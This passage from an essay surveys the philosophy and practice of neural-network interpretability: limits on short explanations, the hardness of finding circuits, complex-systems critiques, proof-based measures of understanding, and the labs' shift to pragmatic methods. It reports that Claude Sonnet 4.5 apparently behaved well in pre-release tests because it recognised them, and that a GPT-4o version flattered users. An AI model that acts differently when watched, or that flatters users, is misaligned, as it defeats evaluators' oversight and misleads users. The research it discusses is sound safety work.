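One of Páez's reasons is that Hempel required laws to be general, while a description of a network is a long list of particular facts about its weights. However, earlier in the same chapter, Páez calls trained models "akin to a law of nature" because they cover infinitely many inputs. A network's weights apply to every input it could receive, as the formula for flat prices applies to every flat. Unlike the law of gravitation, they hold for only one system, but explanations can do without laws of that scope, as Cartwright's camellia example suggests. Erasmus and colleagues could also rely on the mechanist's account of explanation rather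 than Hempel's.

Páez also argues that nobody can check the description, because the hidden layers are inaccessible and many different settings of the weights would predict equally well. A defendant whose score comes from a secret formula could fairly make this complaint, but anyone who has the network can read its weights. The other possible settings matter only to someone who has to infer the weights from the data or the outputs.

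The makers of a network therefore have a true and complete description of it, but that description does not help anyone understand it. A copy of the network has the same inner parts as the original, gives the same outputs, and responds the same way to every intervention. If explanation were only close imitation, the copy would be the best possible explanation, but anyone puzzled by the original would be just as puzzled by the copy.

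Erasmus and colleagues would agree that a list of weights is no help. They think people who demand explainable AI usually want something they can understand, and they define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Páez also thinks the goal should be understanding. On either view, the remaining task is to make the list drastically shorter without losing what matters.

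### Whether an explanation can be much shorter than the network

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, points out that people can take in only so much before an explanation stops helping them. That limit stays roughly fixed while networks grow, so explanations have to leave out more and more. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, write that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might fill a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. That is at least a billion times smaller. They add that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers would probably not have needed such a big model.

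Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that an explanation much simpler than a network must give a different output from the network for at least one input. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function f. Let f be the function the network computes and g a simpler function offered as an explanation, so that K(g) is well below K(f). If g gave the same output as f for every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. That is impossible, because every program that computes f is at least K(f) bits long.

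The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, so it is hard to dispute but limited in what it can establish. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) may be far smaller than the file that holds the network. For example, if a network does addition modulo 113 and gets all 12,769 pairs right, one line of code can reproduce every answer, however many weights the network has. No program can calculate K(f) in general, so nobody can say how much larger a large language model is than the shortest program that computes the same function.

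A simpler explanation is also worth having if it gets only one output wrong. Rao has a stronger result for functions that assign "yes" or "no" to cases at random. The proof shows that any explanation up to about 18% as long as the full table of answers must be wrong about at least a quarter of the cases. Rao claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which can't be right, since someone could list 90% of the table, guess the rest and be wrong about 5% of the cases. A random function still has no good short explanation, but a network that answers new questions correctly is not computing a random function.

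The theorem is limited most by Rao's definition of an explanation as a function that approximates the network and that people can interpret. With this definition, the theorem assumes the mimicry thesis. Consider a telephone directory with a million entries. No short program can print the numbers, so any short imitation of the directory gets nearly all of them wrong. But "the names are in alphabetical order, each with its number beside it" is short and true, and it explains how to find a number and what will happen to an entry if someone changes their name.

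Much of a language model's size may likewise go toward storing facts. To get from "Dallas" to "Austin", Claude 3.5 Haiku first identified the state, Texas, and then its capital. If it handles other cities the same way, one sentence could describe the procedure without listing every city and state the model has stored. The description couldn't replace the model, but people would want it only as an explanation.

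Rao also argues that explanations of single cases can be much simpler than explanations of whole networks, which seems to favour methods such as LIME. Suppose a credit score changes by at most two points for each 1,000-euro change in income, and an applicant scores 70. Anyone who is otherwise identical and whose income is within 500 euros of the applicant's scores between 69 and 71. The statement "The score is 70" therefore imitates the network to within a point for all these people, and it is as simple as an imitation can be, but it explains nothing.

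In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) draws a more sweeping conclusion from a comparison with expert systems, the programs that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. Readable rules that described a language model completely would amount to an expert system, but expert systems were much weaker than language models. Cheng infers that no set of readable rules can cover what language models do, and that their valuable abilities are exactly the ones the rules leave out.

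But the failure of the rules engineers wrote does not show that no better ones exist. Few programmers would have thought of adding numbers by placing them on several circles at once, and researchers found that rule only by studying trained networks. Cheng also assumes, like Rao, that a complete explanation must be able to stand in for the model. Cheng still values partial causal explanations, as long as nobody mistakes them for complete ones.

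### How hard circuits are to find

A short explanation could exist without anyone being able to find it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard the search is. They call a circuit sufficient if it still gives the network's output with all the other units removed. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete, even for a single input. This makes it hard in the same sense as finding how few facts must change to reverse a network's decision. Requiring the circuit to work for all inputs makes the problem harder still.

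Adolfi and colleagues proved that the search remains hard even when the network has few layers, when a circuit close to the smallest size would be enough, or when the method only has to succeed with high probability.

An easier task is to find a sufficient circuit together with one unit that it can't do without. If units are removed one at a time, in any order, the output is the same at first and different by the end, so at some point removing a single unit changes it. Testing the output halfway through the order narrows the search to one half, and repeated halving finds such a point in about ten tests for 1,000 units. The units left just before that removal form a sufficient circuit, and the next unit removed is essential to it, but hundreds of the others may be superfluous.

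Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain the mixed record of existing methods. One popular program removes a component, keeps it out if the network's behaviour hardly changes, and moves on to the next. It runs too quickly to be solving the hard problem, but it is well suited to the easier one. Researchers who use it can expect circuits with unnecessary parts, and circuits that match the network on the test inputs but not on others.

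Some other useful checks are feasible. Researchers who suspect that ten particular units can substitute for one another can test all 1,024 combinations of them. Researchers can also easily find units that respond to one group of inputs but not another by looking at each unit in turn.

The proofs cover the worst cases among networks without attention. Transformers contain networks of this kind, so the difficulty carries over to searches for individual units inside them. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They conclude that the difficulty "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks, because researchers can ask more modest questions. Biologists, for example, explained the nerve impulse without working out the smallest set of molecules that could produce one.

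### Weather, cells and networks

Hendrycks and Hiscott's main argument is about complex systems, in which a huge number of parts affect one another through many weak connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think looking for circuits in a neural network is a similar mistake. They prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many units. Researchers can use it, for example, to detect a pattern linked to honesty and strengthen it.

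Complexity doesn't make explanation impossible, since we have explanations of storms and cells. Hendrycks and Hiscott claim that explanations of complex systems should start from large-scale properties, not that these systems can't be explained. Sarkar makes the related point that engineers can model how fluids flow with equations that ignore the molecules.

However, biologists have also worked at smaller scales. After Hodgkin and Huxley explained the nerve impulse in terms of currents, others studied the ion channels that carry them. Meteorologists already know to measure pressure, temperature and moisture, but researchers who study neural networks are still looking for the equivalent quantities and may have to examine small parts of the networks to find them.

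A forum post, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, says that a separation of scales makes large-scale explanation possible. An engineer can check a bridge without knowing how the crystals in its steel are arranged, because the small scale affects the large one only through a few quantities, such as heat and strain. If networks have a similar separation, researchers could follow high-level behaviour such as deception without tracing every unit. The post presents this as plausible but doesn't claim that it is more likely than not.

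The same post responds to proofs that interpretation is hard in the worst case. A network could in principle hide its workings so well that no method could uncover them. But no method can verify every computer program either, and programmers still verify many real ones, including versions of the Linux kernel. Training finds only programs it can learn step by step from data, and these may be much easier to analyse than the worst possible ones.

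Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Having built them does not help much with understanding the algorithm, for the same reason that Guest and colleagues' argument is limited. Their being closed and deterministic does help, because it allows the precise interventions that Geiger and colleagues describe.

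Hendrycks and Hiscott's review of past results is more worrying than their analogy. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months studying a single ability of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. They found a group of units that seemed responsible, but they did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Other researchers found a unit in BERT that appeared to respond to one kind of sentence, but when they tried a different collection of texts, it responded to another kind. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

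Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent". Potts disagrees, citing a 2013 study that built a better image classifier by using a method for looking inside such models. Studying how transformers represent word order also helped engineers build models that can handle very long texts. But Potts concedes that this research has not come close to making AI safe. When one version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour. OpenAI corrected this by changing the training and the instructions and, as far as the public knows, did not need to find the circuit responsible.

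### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Both sides in this dispute would benefit from a way to measure how much of a network someone has explained. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes one based on the idea that someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate with less effort than someone who doesn't.

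One test of the idea used small transformers that pick out the largest number in a list. If the lists contain four numbers from 0 to 63, anyone can prove how accurate such a network is by running it on all 16,777,216 lists, without understanding how it works. Someone who thinks the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it can check the weights instead. They can confirm that each number attracts more attention than every smaller one, which takes 2,016 comparisons, and that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. They then have to calculate how much the other numbers in the list could interfere.

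The resulting proof guarantees a minimum accuracy. If the network is right 99% of the time and a short proof guarantees only 40%, the explanation behind the proof leaves something out. A shorter proof means the explanation simplifies more, and a smaller gap between the guaranteed and true accuracy means it is more faithful. This is a stricter test than matching outputs, because the proof is valid only if the network's weights have the properties described in the explanation.

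In these experiments, more understanding led to shorter proofs, though the researchers call the evidence preliminary. They could not shorten the part of the proof about how the network turns the number it attends to into its output, and the work taught them nothing fundamentally new about the network. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. If an explanation leaves out 1,000 effects of up to 0.01 each, they would usually mostly cancel, and a typical total might be 0.3. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, where they all have the same sign and add up to 10.

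Wilson Wu and colleagues later applied the method to networks that combine two reorderings of a list. Two rival explanations of these networks already existed, but neither led to a useful guarantee. Their own explanation, which drew on both, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. The test therefore gave a clear reason to prefer one explanation, but only for small networks with a precisely defined task. Nobody can list every possible input to a language model or say what the right output would be for each.

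### What research teams now aim for

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its mechanistic interpretability team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now picks specific safety problems and tests its methods on tasks with measurable results. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had earlier led the work that explained in detail how a network performs modular addition. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued that simple methods sometimes work better than complex ones.

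The main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misbehaviour fell unexpectedly to zero. Researchers suspected that the model was behaving well because it recognised the tests. When they subtracted a pattern of internal activity linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. This intervention supports a causal explanation, that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, but it leaves almost everything else about the model unexplained.

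*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team changed direction. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how well they reconstructed a network's activity from a small number of features. The team improved those scores without learning what a given score meant for understanding the network. It learned much more from trying practical tasks, including that classifiers built from these features mostly did not cope better with unfamiliar data, although it had predicted they would. The post calls near-complete reverse-engineering "far out of reach", but doesn't rule out success with more time and investment.

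Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sounded more optimistic in April 2025, when he called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that the comparison supports their own view, because an MRI scan can show which areas of the brain are active during a task but cannot trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

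Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, still wants to understand networks completely and defends that goal as a personal view in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares partial methods to changing a program's settings until it seems to work, which gives no warning of when it will stop working. There has been progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and units, but it does so in networks it trained from scratch to have very few connections, which Gao acknowledges makes the comparison harder. Gao also reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding devised so far.

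One reader of Gao's post doubted that complete understanding is possible even in principle, because the world is full of detail, AI systems absorb much of it, and no person could hold it all in mind. Answering one question at a time would not help, the reader argued, because being fully certain of any answer requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would overturn it. Researchers could settle for strong evidence instead, but then the reader saw little reason to call the programme ambitious rather than pragmatic.
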